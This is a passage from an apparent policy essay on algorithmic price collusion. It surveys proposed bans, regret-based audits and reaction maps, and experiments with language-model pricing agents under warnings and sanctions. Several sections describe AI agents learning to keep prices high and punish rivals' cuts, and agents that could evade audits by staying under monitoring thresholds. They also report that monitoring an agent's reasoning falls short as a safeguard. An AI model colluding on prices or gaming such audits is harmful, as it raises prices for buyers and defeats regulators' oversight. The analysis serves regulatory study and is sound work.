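The proposal is to prohibit pricing algorithms that carry out a collusive scheme, whether or not their owners agreed on anything. In a passage that Sethi quotes, Harrington describes collusion as a scheme that rewards a firm for keeping to a supracompetitive outcome and punishes it for departing from it.

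To look for this property, a court could have an expert read the code if a programmer wrote the pricing rule. A learning agent's pricing rule isn't written out in its code, so the expert would run a copy of the agent, feed it chosen price histories and record its responses. Sethi illustrates this method with a computer game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. A trained agent seemed to have learned to collect the coin, but when researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the far end.

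In the duopoly example, the expert could run each copy twice, once as if both sellers had charged 6 in the previous round and once as if the rival had cut its price to 4.5.

| Agent | Its price after both charged 6 | Its price after the rival cut to 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises profit one round at a time | 4.5 | 4.125 |
| Charges 6 and punishes cuts | 6 | 4 |
| Matches the rival's last price | 6 | 4.5 |
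| Never learned that undercutting pays | 6 | 6 |

A court would need both the run with a price cut and the run without one to find that an agent rewards high prices and also punishes cuts. After a cut, the competitive agent charges 4.125 and the punishing agent charges 4, a difference that ordinary noise in a real market could hide. Without a cut, the two are easy to tell apart, because the competitive agent undercuts a rival charging 6 and the punishing agent does not.

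Turner objected that no court can order a seller to ignore its rivals' likely reactions. Testing the pricing agent answers much of this objection. An expert can rerun the agent with one price changed and see how it responds, which is impossible with a human manager. The court could then order the owner to remove a specific reaction without deciding what price is lawful.

The ban would not cover the agent in the last row, although its high price harms buyers just as much.

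### What would the owner have to change?

Sethi recognises that deleting a learning agent achieves less than deleting a fixed rule, because the agent's replacement may learn the same strategy. Sethi therefore proposes changing the training in one of two ways.

One proposal is to limit the agent's memory. Sethi quotes Calvano and colleagues, who say that agents without memory "cannot genuinely collude" because they cannot punish a rival's past price cut. Sethi would keep rivals' past prices out of the agent's data but let it respond to their "current or recent" ones. That exception is too generous, because many of the Q-learning experiments gave agents only the previous round's prices, which was enough for Calvano's agents to learn to punish price cuts.

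A stricter limit might still fail in a steady market, because an agent could detect a rival's price cut from its own sales. Suppose an agent knows the demand formula but cannot see its rival's price. It charges 6 and sells 4.5 units instead of the usual 6. Since its sales equal 12 − 2 × 6 + (rival's price), the rival must have charged 4.5. Hiding the rival's price could also raise prices, because in Wu and Zeevi's model sellers who leave it out of their estimates can settle on high prices by mistake.

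Sethi's other remedy is to reduce the agent's reward during training when its strategy resembles rewarding and punishing rivals. In the example, a price of 6 earns each seller 4 more per round than the competitive price, so a penalty of more than 4 per round would make coordination unattractive. It is hard to decide when to apply the penalty. Schwartz (2026) points out in *Anticompetitive Interdependence in “Gullible” Pricing Algorithms* that an agent may raise its price to invite a rival to follow or to find out whether customers will pay more. These two kinds of price increase look the same for the first few rounds, and penalizing both would discourage the experiments an agent needs to learn about demand.

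### Limits on reacting to rivals

MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* that the focus on collusion is too narrow, because algorithms can raise prices in competitive markets without it. A single firm with a superior algorithm can, in their view, start the process.

In the duopoly example, one seller reprices once a day, and the other uses software that responds within seconds with its best price for a single round. The slower seller knows that a higher price will bring a higher response, so it does best to charge about 4.29. The faster seller then charges about 4.07. They earn about 32.1 and 33.2 respectively, compared with 32 each at the competitive price. Harrington's ban would not apply because the software only makes its best response and does not punish the other seller.

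MacKay and Weinstein therefore favour regulating when and how firms set prices, drawing on the government's response to new pricing methods in the early twentieth century. A rule on timing might require both sellers to change their prices at the same moment each day. The faster seller would lose its advantage, and both prices would return to 4 if each seller looked only one round ahead. But the rule would do little about the test case, because patient agents that reprice once a day can still punish a price cut the next day, which gives them ample reason not to make one.

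A rule about how agents set prices might forbid them to use rivals' prices at all. This would be easier to enforce than a ban on punishing rivals' price cuts, because an inspector would only have to check what data an agent receives, not interpret its strategy. But it would also stop a shop from automatically matching a cheaper competitor, and agents could get around it by inferring a rival's price cut from their own sales.

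### Programs too simple to collude on purpose

Much of this debate assumes capable agents, but Schwartz is more worried about crude ones, which he calls "gullible". Amazon and Walmart offer sellers tools that copy a competitor's price. Sellers can usually set which competitor to follow, how far above or below it to price, and a minimum and maximum price. In 2015, roughly a third of about 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon had sellers who used this kind of pricing.

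Two booksellers on Amazon used pricing programs that pushed each other's prices up by mistake. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each full cycle raised both prices by about 27 per cent, until a book about flies was priced at more than $23 million. Schwartz observes that a maximum price would have made the error harder to notice, because both programs would have stopped at the highest plausible price and stayed there.

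Matching can also let a rival set the market price. Suppose one seller in the duopoly example instantly matches whatever the other charges. The other then sells 12 − (own price) units, as if one owner controlled both businesses, so its best price is the single owner's price of 6. Even an agent that maximised only the current round's profit would choose this price, without threatening anybody. If the match came a round late, such an agent would keep undercutting, and the price would fall to 4.

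The FTC alleges that Amazon exploited this kind of behaviour with a program called Project Nessie. According to the complaint, Nessie predicted whether other online shops would follow a price increase, raised Amazon's price when they probably would, and reversed the increase if they did not. The agency says Nessie earned Amazon more than $1 billion in extra profit. In September 2024 a federal court refused to dismiss the claim under Section 5 of the FTC Act. The judge relied on allegations that Amazon intended to harm competition, whereas Schwartz is concerned with similar results that nobody intended.

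Schwartz thinks antitrust law is the wrong tool for these cases and proposes a duty of care, modelled on proposals to hold software makers liable for weak security. Anyone who uses a pricing program would have to make sure it is not unreasonably gullible. At a minimum, the program would have to check whether a lower price would earn more. Congress would probably have to create the duty by amending the FTC Act. The FTC could enforce it against marketplaces that supply the tools, without pursuing thousands of small shops.

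In the duopoly example, a program that made this check would find that a price of 4.5 earns 40.5 against a rival charging 6, and would stop matching the rival's price. The duty could also reach a learning agent that charges 6 because it never learned that 4.5 earns more, a case Harrington's ban would miss. But it would not reach the agents in the test case, which have made the check and stay at 6 because they expect retaliation.

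Schwartz accepts this gap and thinks agents that sophisticated are not yet feasible in real markets. This was doubtful even in January 2026, since Fish and colleagues had already shown that language models without special training could reach high prices in simulations. Schwartz also acknowledges that the duty might push small sellers toward a few large vendors, which would increase the risks of shared tools.

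### The case for leaving the rule alone

The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, calls limits on algorithmic pricing misguided. It argues that pricing algorithms allocate goods more efficiently and can intensify price competition, and that critics blame the software for harm that comes from the wider market. An agent that cuts prices quickly when demand falls helps buyers, but a firm that fears a lawsuit might switch it off.

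Uncertainty about how often independent agents coordinate strengthens this case. Most of the evidence comes from one simulated market, where differences between agents often weakened coordination. The best field evidence, from German petrol stations, may not concern independent agents. Sethi describes the software in that study as the product of one company, a2i Systems, and uses the results to support the test for shared tools.

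If coordination is rare, even a good test will produce mostly false accusations. Suppose agents coordinate in 1 market in 100, and a test finds every such case but wrongly flags 5 in 100 of the rest. Testing 100 markets would produce about six findings, and about five would be wrong. Authorities could reduce this problem by testing agents only where other evidence suggests that prices are too high.

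Firms would also struggle to know what the law allowed. In the duopoly example, a competitive seller responds to a rival's price cut of 1 by cutting its own price by 0.25. If each seller's customers were one and a half times as sensitive to the rival's price, the competitive response would be a cut of 0.375. A firm that does not know its own demand that precisely cannot tell whether its agent is responding competitively or punishing the rival for its cut. Remedies would also remain a problem, because an owner could retrain an agent as ordered and end up with one that coordinates in a new way.

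These objections are strong against large retrospective penalties but weaker against an order that applies only to the future. Under Sethi's reading of Section 1, an owner who had asked its agent only for profit could owe three times the overcharges on both sellers' sales. If a court instead tells one firm to remove one tested reaction from its agent, the firm knows what it must do. If that order is mistaken, the firm loses little more than the work of retraining and whatever the old agent did better.

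### The same two agents under each rule

| Rule | Result in the test case | Proof needed | Likely mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1 as courts apply it | Lawful | An agreement between the owners | Leaves buyers without a remedy |
| Sethi's reading of Section 1 | Unlawful, with damages for the past | Tests showing that the agents reward high prices and punish cuts | Punishes owners who could not foresee liability; may treat a competitive reply as collusion |
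| Fisher's injunction and Hovenkamp's approach | Lawful | A shared tool that raises prices, or a commitment to follow its advice | Miss separate agents |
| Harrington's ban | Unlawful to use these agents | The same tests, but no agreement | Misses agents that never learned to undercut |
| Limits of the kind MacKay and Weinstein favour | Depends on the limit; a ban on using rivals' prices would cover both agents | Records of the agents' data or the timing of price changes | Stop useful price matching; agents may adapt |
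| Schwartz's duty of care | Probably lawful | That an agent fails to check whether a lower price would earn more | Misses capable agents |

Harrington's ban fits the test case best because it addresses what keeps the price at 6 without calling two separate decisions an agreement. Legislators should enact it, since courts would have to stretch Section 1 to reach the same result. Sethi warns against leaving enforcement to one agency and notes that private plaintiffs brought most algorithmic collusion cases first. A statute could address that concern by letting buyers ask a court for an order against the agent. It should not give them triple damages until courts have learned how often the tests are wrong.

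## Can price records show that an agent is not colluding?

A court applying Harrington's ban would run a copy of the agent and watch how it reacts to a rival's price cut. But the copy may behave differently in the test than the agent does in the market. Real agents take in far more kinds of data than an expert could test, and an owner might hide the reaction, as Volkswagen did with software that kept a car's emissions low only during tests. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, raise both problems and propose an audit that uses records the agent keeps while it is selling, without running the agent. The regulator checks whether the seller's prices were good responses to the market it faced.

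The regulator needs no evidence of contact between sellers. It audits one seller at a time, so a seller can choose to price in a way that passes, whatever its rivals do. The audit also allows prices to move together for reasons such as shared knowledge of demand. For example, hotels in a business district all charge more on weekdays because they know demand is higher then.

### Calibrated regret

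The audit measures calibrated regret, which is how much more a seller could have earned by replacing each price it chose with its best alternative in the same rounds. Write p_t for the price the seller charged in round t, and x_t(p) for the number of units it would have sold at price p in that round, given what its rivals actually charged. If each unit costs the seller c, its profit at price p is

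u_t(p) = (p − c) × x_t(p)

A replacement rule, written σ, swaps each price for another, for example "4.5 wherever the seller charged 6, and no change wherever it charged 5". Over T rounds,

calibrated regret = the maximum over all rules σ of (1/T) × Σ [u_t(σ(p_t)) − u_t(p_t)]

In the duopoly example, a seller that charges 6 against a rival's 6 earns 36 a round. Switching to 4.5 would have earned it 40.5, so its regret is 4.5 a round. If both charge the competitive price of 4, no other price would earn the seller more, so its regret is zero. A regulator that set the regret limit at 1 a round would fail the seller when both charge 6 and pass it when both charge 4.

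By design, the calculation holds the rival's price at 6 in every round, although a real rival might have dropped to 4 after the first cut. A patient agent that stays at 6 because it expects retaliation is maximising its owner's long-run profit, and it would pass a test based on policy regret, which allows for the rival's reaction. Hartline and colleagues regard such outcomes as collusion, so their audit in effect requires a seller to price as if each round were the last.

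If every seller's regret shrinks towards zero, their prices approach a pattern in which no seller could gain in a single round by changing any price it uses. In the duopoly example, the only such pattern is both sellers charging 4. The audit also catches an agent that charges 6 because it never learned that undercutting is profitable, since its regret is 4.5 whatever the reason for the price. Harrington's ban would miss this agent.

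### Why ordinary regret is too weak

Ordinary regret compares a seller's profit with what it would have earned by charging the best single price in every round. A seller that knows something about its customers can earn more than that and still keep prices high.

Hartline and colleagues give an example with two sellers whose unit costs are 0.1 and 0.2. Each buyer's valuations of the two goods are random numbers between 0 and 1. The second seller always charges 0.66, well above its competitive price of about 0.55. The first can tell when a buyer values both goods at 0.5 or less. It charges those buyers 0.3 and everyone else 0.66. This earns it about 0.178 per buyer, slightly more than the 0.177 it could earn from the best single price, so it has no ordinary regret. But if it had charged 0.60 wherever it charged 0.66, it would have earned about 0.191. Calibrated regret captures this missed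 profit because it is calculated separately for each price the seller charged.

The weakness does not depend on private information. Hartline, Wang and Zhang prove in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) that one seller can manipulate a rival that uses any of a common family of learning algorithms. Both sellers then charge more than the competitive price in a substantial share of rounds and earn more than they would by competing, yet each seller's ordinary regret shrinks to zero.

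### What the seller must record

In each round, the seller must record the price it charged, the number of units it sold, and the probability with which its agent chose each possible price. It does not have to hand over its code, its rivals' prices or an estimate of demand.

The probabilities matter because nobody can observe what the seller would have sold at a price it did not charge. The auditor estimates those sales by treating the agent's random price choices as experiments. Suppose an agent in the duopoly example may charge 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 or 6, and picks 6 with probability 0.96 and each of the others with probability 0.01. When it charges 4.5 against a rival's 6, it sells 9 units. The auditor divides 9 by 0.01 to get 900, counts zero for every other round, and averages over all rounds. Since 4.5 comes up about once in a hundred rounds, the average tends towards 9, the number of units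 the agent sells at that price.

Random pricing costs a competitive seller little. Suppose a rival charges 4 and the agent normally charges 4 too. If the agent picks each of the other four prices 1 per cent of the time, it loses 0.15 a round out of 32. If it picks each of them 5 per cent of the time, it loses 0.75.

The harder problem is the number of rounds. The test adds an error margin to the estimated regret, and the seller passes only if the total is no more than twice a target level r. The margin is large when the agent has rarely experimented, so a seller cannot pass by keeping poor records. With k possible prices, a highest price of P, sales scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a lowest probability π for any price the agent uses, the test is reliable with probability 1 − α once the number of rounds reaches

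2 × ln(2k²/α) × (kP/r)² × (1/π + 1)²

Suppose a regulator in the duopoly example wants to pass sellers whose regret is 2.25 or less and fail those whose regret is 4.5 or more, with 95 per cent confidence. If the agent tries each unusual price 1 per cent of the time, the regulator needs about 2.5 billion rounds, according to the formula. At 5 per cent, the regulator needs about 108 million, which would take a seller that reprices every minute about 200 years. Even a seller with no regret would still need a quarter as many rounds to pass, because of the error margin.

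Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is large and think the audit is better suited to online markets with very frequent sales. If each visitor counts as a round, an online shop with a million visitors a day would have 108 million rounds in under four months. But the shop would have to show different visitors different prices at random, which customers may resent.

### Prices the seller never charges

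The 2024 test works only if the agent has some chance of choosing each possible price in every round. A shop may have good reasons to avoid some prices, such as always charging 2.99 instead of 3.00. The 2025 paper therefore replaces the estimate with a pessimistic one. For a price the seller never tried, the auditor assumes the seller would have sold as many units as it did at the nearest lower price it tried. If the seller tried no lower price, the auditor assumes the highest possible sales.

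This works well for small gaps. If the shop sells 100 units at 2.99, the auditor assumes it would also sell 100 at 3.00, which overstates its regret by at most 1. Large gaps can produce a much larger error. A seller in the duopoly example that always charges 4 against a rival's 4 sells 8 units and earns 32. The auditor would assume that it could also sell 8 units at 6 and earn 48, a regret of 16. A perfectly competitive seller would fail the audit because it never charged more, so its records don't show that customers would leave if it did.

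Hartline and colleagues prove that any more lenient test based on these records would pass some sellers with high regret. They also show that an auditor can estimate the probabilities from how often the agent charged each price, if the agent changes its behaviour slowly.

### When the regulator does not know the costs

A price that is too high for a seller with low costs may be competitive for one with high costs. In the duopoly example, a seller with a unit cost of c does best in a single round by charging 3 + c/2 plus a quarter of the rival's price. The table shows how a seller's regret when both sellers charge 6 depends on the cost the auditor assumes.

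| Assumed unit cost | Best reply to a price of 6 | Regret from charging 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 |

The audit uses whichever plausible cost gives the lowest regret. If the regulator can't rule out a cost of 3, two sellers whose real cost is zero can charge 6 and pass. Better cost information reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. If the regulator knows only that the cost is between 0 and 1, both sellers can charge 4.67 with no apparent regret. They earn about 34.2 each, which gives them more than half of the extra profit they would get at 6.

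An agent can benefit from this uncertainty even if no one lies about costs. Hartline and colleagues ran 100 simulations, each a million rounds long, of two Q-learning agents competing in the market with costs of 0.1 and 0.2. Each agent knew its true cost. Their prices usually settled at 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the competitive outcome most profitable for sellers. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 when calculated with its true cost, but about 0.003 with an assumed cost of 0.3. Under a regret limit of 0.006, the seller would fail if the regulator knew its true cost, but pass if the regulator thought 0.3 was plausible.

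These agents remembered no past prices, so they could not have been punishing each other. They priced high because they had learned badly, and the audit detects this if the regulator knows the cost.

The experiment gives less support to the test as a whole, because comparing 0.012 with 0.006 leaves out the error margin. The agents picked a price at random only 1 per cent of the time, and those picks were spread over 19 prices. Under the paper's formula, the margin after a million rounds would be about 150 at 95 per cent confidence, although no seller in this market could earn as much as 1 a round. Every seller, including a competitive one, would therefore fail the formal test.

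Hartline and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate what costs are reasonable in the market, and that outside pricing tools record the costs their clients enter. This would be fairly easy for a shop that resells goods, since it has invoices. It would be much harder for a hotel or an airline, because the main cost of selling a room or a seat today may be losing the chance to sell it for more later, which doesn't appear on any invoice.

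### Why both sellers must pass

High prices can persist if only one seller passes the test. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, study two sellers of identical goods, where the cheaper one takes the whole market and competition would drive the price almost to zero. One seller uses a learning algorithm whose calibrated regret shrinks to zero. The other draws its prices at random from a fixed distribution, without reacting to anything. This second seller earns the most by spreading its prices between about 37 per cent of the monopoly price and the full monopoly price. The first then learns to charge close to the monopoly price, because it still makes sales when the second charges more, and a lower price would not earn it more overall. The second is usually cheaper and makes most of the sales. The theorems guarantee an average price of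 only a small fraction of the monopoly price, but in numerical results the average is about 74 per cent of the monopoly price or more.

Neither seller threatens the other, so a test that looks for punishment would find none. Neither seller can gain much by switching to another algorithm, either. Hartline and colleagues reply that their audit would catch the seller with the fixed probabilities, because it could usually have earned more by charging just below the first seller's price. They are right, but only if the regulator audits that seller too. If a law covered learning algorithms but exempted fixed prices, or prices set by people, sellers could still reach high prices this way.

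When goods differ, the regret may also be too small to detect. In the duopoly example, a seller that commits to a price of 4.29 leads a rival that maximises profit one round at a time to charge 4.07. The first seller's regret is only about 0.14 a round, roughly what a competitive seller loses by running the random experiments the audit needs.

### Honest sellers who fail

A seller can have high regret simply because its agent is bad at pricing. In a review of the field, *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) accepts that the audit cannot distinguish a seller that strategically commits to a high price from one that charges it out of ignorance. The 2025 paper argues that this matters little, because good algorithms are readily available and a firm that wants profit has no reason to use an agent that fails to pursue it. This argument is persuasive for a large retailer,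 but less so for a small shop that bought a tool it cannot evaluate, or for an agent that has just started learning and still has to try bad prices.

The audit can also penalise low prices. A seller in the duopoly example that charges 3 against a rival's 4 earns 30 when it could have earned 32 by charging 4, so its regret is 2. The seller may be trying to win customers who will return, a benefit the calculation ignores because it treats each round separately. A competition authority should not punish a seller for charging too little, and could avoid doing so by counting only replacements that lower the price. In the example, this would still rule out high prices, because two sellers that cannot gain from a price cut cannot be charging more than 4.

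In theory, the audit can handle changing demand, because it compares prices within each round and allows demand to differ between rounds, but changing costs can make honest sellers fail. Suppose both sellers' unit cost is zero in half the rounds and 3 in the other half. The competitive price is then 4 in the low-cost rounds and 6 in the high-cost ones. An auditor who assumes one cost for the whole period will find the lowest regret at an assumed cost of 1.5. That regret is still 1.125 a round, so two honest sellers would fail a test with a limit of 1. Petrol stations are an obvious case, because their wholesale costs change constantly. The auditor could compare only rounds with similar costs, but each comparison would then include fewer rounds.

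### Mapping how agents react

Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, try to detect collusion without knowing costs or demand. An auditor stops both agents from learning and determines what each would charge after every possible pair of prices. The results form a map from each pair of prices to the next. In the duopoly example with five possible prices, the map has 25 points.

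Suppose two agents both charge 6, respond to any other pair of prices by both charging 4 once, and then return to 6. Every path back to 6 on the map passes through the point where both charge 4. If the agents instead charge 4 whatever happened before, every point leads directly to the one where both charge 4. Eschenbaum and Meylahn measure such differences, including the size of the largest bottleneck and the average length of the path back. They trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning agents, some competitive and some not, and compared three of these measures with how far profits exceeded the competitive level. The correlations, between 0.57 and 0.67 in absolute value, are strong enough to help decide which markets to investigate but too weak to show that a particular pair of agents is colluding.

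The method misses agents that punish a price cut by charging 4 forever, because most of their map looks competitive. In a simpler game with three prices, 27 of the 28 equilibria that the method classes as competitive contain this kind of permanent punishment. The method would also miss two agents that always charge 6. Their map has the same shape as that of two agents that always charge 4, and the method does not take the price level into account.

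| Agents | Regret audit, with known costs and enough records | Map of reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Charge 6, punish a cut briefly, then return to 6 | Fail | Likely to look suspicious |
| Charge 6 and punish a cut for ever | Fail | Look competitive |
| Charge 6 because they never learned to undercut, and ignore past prices | Fail | Look competitive |
| Always charge 4, apart from random experiments | Pass | Look competitive |

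The regret audit covers more kinds of agent than the map and requires only one seller's records, but the auditor must know costs. When costs are in doubt, an authority could use the map instead, though it would need access to both agents.

### What a pass or a failure should mean in law

Hartline and colleagues propose requiring every seller that uses a pricing algorithm to pass an audit, and treating failure as a per se violation. Where costs are uncertain, they would add an inquiry similar to the rule of reason. But a failed audit does not show the agreement that Section 1 requires, so legislators would have to create the violation. They would also have to accept that it covers sellers whose only fault is bad software.

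Failing a regret test would add little as a plus factor, because it shows only that a seller gave up short-term profit. The Third Circuit gave that kind of evidence little weight in *Valspar*. Sethi would let courts infer an agreement from a test that looks for rewards and punishments, but regret can be high without either.

Chassang and Ortner (2022), in *Regulating Collusion*, think statistical tests could help plaintiffs earlier in a case, when they must meet the *Twombly* standard, because a good test filters out the weak claims that worried the Supreme Court. Plaintiffs may be able to run such tests on public data, such as bids in government auctions. A government agency could also run the regret audit at this stage, but private plaintiffs could not, because they cannot yet obtain the seller's records. If the agency finds high regret but no conspiracy, it could negotiate a settlement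 that changes the agent or try to bring new sellers into the market.

Competitive firms should rarely fail a test used in this way. In *Screening Adaptive Cartels*, Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2022) call a test safe if competitive firms pass with a probability that approaches one, whatever the market conditions. They prove that using safe tests to decide whom to investigate doesn't harm competitive industries or create new ways to collude, even when cartels adapt to the tests. An unsafe test could help a cartel, because a member that cut its price might be investigated. The regret audit is not yet safe, since a competitive seller can fail if its costs change or its agent experiments too little.

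A pass would be most useful as a safe harbour, which protects sellers from liability if they meet a defined standard. Under a statute like Harrington's, a seller that kept the records and proved its costs could use a pass as a defence. Sellers that found random pricing too expensive could forgo this defence and risk a direct test of the agent. The protection should cover only the period audited, because the records don't show how the agent might behave later. It should not extend to Section 1, because owners who had agreed on a price of 6 could pass by making a cost of 3 look plausible.

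A failure should lead an authority to test the agent directly, but should not by itself make the seller liable. If that test shows that the agent punishes price cuts, the authority could order the owner to remove the reaction. If it shows only that the agent never learned to undercut, the authority could tell the owner that cutting the price to 4.5 would earn it 4.5 more a round, which would give it good reason to do so without an order.

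## Can an agent's objective and instructions be audited?

An auditor needs more access to test an agent directly than to check price records. How much more depends on whether the auditor examines the reward or fine-tuning target, the written instructions, the training data, or the agent's behaviour in a simulated market. Documents can show that a seller meant to keep prices high, but an agent may still keep its price high, at 6, even if its documents show no such intent.

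### What the documents can reveal

To read the reward or fine-tuning target, an auditor needs the training code from whoever trained the agent. Some rewards would be strong evidence against the owner. In the duopoly example, an agent rewarded for its rival's profit as well as its owner's would match a price of 6 even in a one-round market, and the owner would struggle to explain why it wanted a competitor to profit. Most sellers would reward only their own profit, though, and agents trained on that reward can charge very different prices.

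In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained a small open language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to set prices in the market that Calvano and colleagues built. They rewarded every agent for its own discounted profit but varied the rival it trained against. Agents that trained against copies of themselves learned to add a fixed markup and charged about the competitive price. Agents that trained against a rival that repeated their last price learned to charge about the monopoly price. When Tran and Yu paired one of this second group with a copy of itself, both charged twice their cost and earned 1.5 times the competitive profit. An auditor who read only the reward could not have told the two kinds of agent apart.

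The owner can hand over the written instructions, and a person can read them in minutes. The auditor should also ask for the notes an agent writes to itself and any documents it consults, because they can influence the price too. An order to punish price cuts would be easy to spot, but a stray number might matter as much. When Tran and Yu added a reference price to the prompt, 12 of the 19 trained agents they tested charged that price instead of the one they had learned. If two competitors' prompts contained the same unpublished figure, a court would want to know where it came from. An auditor can learn much less from an ordinary request for long-run profit, since Fish and colleagues got clearly different prices when they ended the same request in two innocent-looking ways.

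Training data is the hardest to inspect. Usually only the developer has it, and a general-purpose model learns from more text than any auditor could read. With a specialised tool, the auditor can check for competitors' confidential records, which the RealPage decree restricts. If the agent learned by playing against simulated rivals, the auditor should examine those too. A seller that built a simulated rival to teach its agent retaliation would leave evidence of its purpose. But a seller could innocently get a similar result by training its agent on the real history of a market where competitors often matched price cuts.

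Computer scientists have proved that no general method can determine from code alone how every program will behave. An auditor usually has to run an agent to learn what it does after a price cut.

### A test market

For this the auditor needs permission to run the agent but does not need to see inside it. The market that Calvano and colleagues built would be a natural starting point, because its competitive price (1.47) and single owner's price (1.92) are known. An audit could go as follows:

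1. Run the agent as the only seller, to check that it can find a profitable price at all.
2. Run it against a copy of itself, then against different rivals, such as another developer's model, a program that always makes the best single-round reply, and a program that undercuts at random.
3. Repeat these runs with different time horizons and wordings, starting with the owner's actual instructions.
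4. Once prices settle, force one seller to cut its price and observe how the other responds.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports a check like the one in step 1, where the model came within 1 per cent of the best price by round 224. An agent that fails this check may charge too much simply because it is bad at pricing.

Tran and Yu add a useful variation by multiplying every price and cost by ten. This changes nothing economically, but it lowered the average price of another small model, Qwen3-8B, from 1.86 to 0.98 on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the single owner's price. Part of the model's high price therefore came from the size of the numbers in the prompt rather than from strategy.

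To test a forced cut, Tran and Yu copy a running market, including the agents' notes, and change one price in the copy. Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and one seller's price is cut to 1.63 in the copy. If the other seller then charges 1.63 in the copy but stays at 1.81 in the original, the cut caused the response. A competitive seller in this market would also match 29 to 44 per cent of a cut, so a response alone does not show punishment. The auditor has to look for a larger response and check whether the cut lost money for the seller that made it.

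Correlations in ordinary price records are a poor substitute for auditing an agent's objective and instructions. Tran and Yu told an agent to consider only the current round, so it had no reason to punish its rival. Its prices still followed the rival's previous prices, a pattern that Fish and colleagues had considered consistent with punishment.

The forced cut also reveals differences between agents that look identical from outside. Tran and Yu trained some agents against a rival that often undercut them, and these agents learned to match its cuts. When paired with their own copies, they too charged twice their cost. In one such pair, a 10 per cent cut lost money because the other agent matched it in full. The same cut was profitable against agents that had trained with the copying rival, because they did not react. But the deterrent was weak, as it worked in only four of nine training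 runs and cuts of up to 5 per cent were still profitable.

An agent may also punish price cuts without keeping prices high. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fully matched a 10 per cent cut but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. An authority enforcing Harrington's ban would need to show both the high price and the agent's reaction to price cuts.

| Result in the test market | Possible legal significance |
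|---|---|
| The price is high, but the agent ignores a rival's cut | Poor pricing, which Schwartz's duty of care might cover; no sign of punishment |
| The price is high, and the agent's response makes a cut unprofitable | A violation of Harrington's ban; in Europe, evidence of the deterrent needed for collective dominance |
| Removing one instruction lowers the price and costs the owner no other benefit | Evidence of purpose under Section 5 of the FTC Act, if the owner knew |
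| The agent proposes a price to a rival or accepts a rival's proposal | Evidence of an agreement or concerted practice, if a court attributes the messages to the owners |

A badly designed test can miss punishment. Tran and Yu taught some agents to start price wars by forcing price wars during training. In three of four runs, the agents later started price wars only in circumstances like those in training, such as early in a session. An auditor who tried only one price cut, at one price, could have missed the punishment. Auditors should therefore vary the size, length and timing of the cuts.

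It is hard to build a test market that resembles the real one closely enough to persuade a court, especially if the owner disputes the demand formula. Cost is a smaller obstacle, since Tran and Yu spent only about $245 on OpenAI's models.

Many language models also write out their reasoning before choosing a price, but *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) finds that monitoring this reasoning is not a sufficient safeguard on its own.

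### Written warnings and enforced penalties

If an audit finds that an agent keeps prices high, the authority must decide what would lower them. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested three safeguards on pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents. It used the two wordings from Fish and colleagues, with seven runs for each combination. The table gives average prices over the last 50 of 300 rounds.

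| Safeguard | Profitability wording | Undercutting reminder | Competitive price | Runs above it, profitability wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 | 7 of 7 |
| Written warning | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 | 6 of 7 |
| Penalty deducted from profit | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.39 | 0 of 7 |

The agents were warned that a regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained high prices "may trigger intervention or penalties". The warning lowered the average price when combined with the profitability wording but not with the undercutting reminder. In the second case the average rose slightly, which could be chance with so few runs.

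The penalty reduced the profit figures the agents received, but nobody told them about it. In each round, the simulated regulator added 15 per cent of a seller's overcharge to a running total, which otherwise shrank by a tenth. The overcharge was the amount by which the seller's price exceeded the competitive price, multiplied by the units sold. The regulator then multiplied the running total by a probability of detection, which rose with the average price over the last 25 rounds, and deducted the result from the seller's profit.

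Prices came close to the competitive level, but the penalty was too small to make every higher price unprofitable. If both sellers charged 1.65 indefinitely, each would earn about 28.9 a round and lose about 2.1 in penalties, leaving about 26.8, compared with 22.3 at the competitive price. The result may not last, because more capable agents might discover this and settle near 1.65.

The third seller charged a random price close to 1.47. Prices fell furthest in this experiment, partly because an extra seller lowers the competitive price itself. An authority cannot simply add a seller to a real market, so this result mainly supports making entry easier.

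*Institutional AI* compares a written prohibition with enforced sanctions more directly. Two firms choose how much of two goods to produce, and they can collude by dividing the market, with each specialising in one good. The study scores each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how far specialisation and concentration exceed the competitive level. It covers six combinations of models, with 90 runs under each of three regimes.

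In the sanctions regime, the rules are public. A monitoring program checks production figures against fixed thresholds and can issue a warning, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, and finally a suspension from the market. A firm can return to good standing by changing its behaviour, and it receives a notice of its current status in each round.

| Regime | Average collusion score | Runs with severe collusion | Average total profit |
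|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50% | 79,829 |
| Written prohibition | 3.02 | 44% | 76,711 |
| Published rules with sanctions | 1.82 | 6% | 66,815 |

The prohibition made little difference on average, but sanctions lowered the collusion score for all six combinations of models. The threat of sanctions alone was seldom enough, since the program had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, imposing 427 fines. The notices also told firms how to recover their standing, so clearer guidance may explain part of the improvement. A more serious weakness is that the program penalised much the same patterns that the study used to measure collusion, so agents could have learned to stay below the thresholds while colluding in some other way.

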